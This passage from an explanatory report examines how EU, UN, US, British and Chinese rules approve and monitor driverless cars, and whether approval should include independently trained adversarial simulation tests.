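EU approval also brings reporting duties. The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that deploys an airbag, causes damage above a certain threshold or injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance. It has a month to report certain other events, including changes it made to fix a significant, newly discovered safety issue.

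Every year, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle's record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before approval. If the safety case predicted one collision per million kilometers and the fleet has five, the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

The annual reports give totals per hour or per kilometer, which may not show whether a specific repair worked. As with Waymo's school bus recall, that may require knowing how often the cars met the situation that used to cause the failure.

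### The United Nations rules at the end of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, a shared text that countries can write into their own law. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it passed on June 24 with support from the United States, China, the EU, Britain and eight other countries, while three countries abstained.

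The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on July 30, but it was not yet in force at the end of 2026. It takes effect six months after circulation unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Officials are still working on guidance about what evidence manufacturers should provide. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

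Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is enough. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits.

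Neither the session reports nor the American regulator's summary of the draft mentions learned adversaries, but the rules appear to leave room for them. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors should choose tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could base the tests on the claims in the safety case and run them in simulation, including at or beyond the edge of the conditions the vehicle was designed for. An assessor could presumably train an adversary to choose such tests, if it stayed within the limits of the simulator.

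### The United States, Britain and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. A company can therefore deploy a driverless car without showing NHTSA any adversarial tests. NHTSA can ask for them later, as it asked Waymo for its simulations after the school bus violations. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes, and in 2026 it sought approval to continue a streamlined version of that requirement for three years.

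The US vote for the global regulation doesn't change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text, but can give notice that it is unable to do so.

The product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases but warned NHTSA that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent checked them. This risk is especially high when a search found no failures, because the developer chooses the adversary, the disturbances it may use and when to stop, and a weak search produces the same result as a thorough one. Consumer Reports also asks for the number of miles driven alongside the crash count.

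Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which driverless vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft UN rules use a similar standard. Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Waymo's Reference Driver is one attempt to supply such criteria, but a regulator might not want to judge a company's cars by the company's own model.

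China's representative told the UN group in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Why aviation could rely more on simulation

Simulated encounters were an important part of the case for accepting ACAS X, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The developers could model ordinary air traffic from radar recordings. They could also compare ACAS X with an existing system, TCAS, on the same encounters, so an error in the traffic model would often affect both results. The simulator didn't have to produce realistic camera images, because ACAS X works from the measured positions and movements of other aircraft.

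Testers used adaptive stress testing to find how ACAS X could fail, and large sets of encounters to estimate how often it would. A regulator of driverless cars could ask for both kinds of evidence, but would have more trouble validating them because human drivers are a much less uniform baseline than TCAS and the software in a driverless fleet may change several times a year.

### Should approval include an adversary?

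Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan make the most developed proposal for including an adversarial test in safety assessments. They want independent assessors to run their two tests, one of driving skills and one that estimates a crash rate in adversarial traffic. The second could reveal rare crashes that a short road test or a fixed list of scenarios would probably miss.

Koopman is the most prominent skeptic of relying on such results, because a car that passes may still encounter surprises that are individually rare but common in total. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, gives a similar warning about approval in general. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) says the UN rules shouldn't be treated as definitive validation of the technology.

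A standard adversary would also give developers a known test to train for. Suppose a driving program has 100 equally harmful weaknesses, and the regulator's adversary can find 60 of them. A developer who trains against that adversary until it finds nothing will reduce the measured failure rate to zero, but 40% of the risk will remain. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, unlike Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests. Tseng and colleagues saw the same effect in their repeated attacks on KataGo.

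The EU regulation partly guards against this by having the authority choose the combinations of speeds, positions and other values for the track tests. For adversarial testing, an independent assessor could similarly train a new adversary against each major release and withhold it from the developer until the test. The assessor wouldn't need the developer's code, since an adversary can work through random seeds alone, as one did with the Trondheim ferry.

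The main obstacle is the compute needed to train so many adversaries, which was also the largest use of compute in the nine rounds of Go training. Assessors would also need a simulator they trusted that could run every company's software. If they used the developer's simulator, even a newly trained adversary would miss any failure that the simulator couldn't reproduce.
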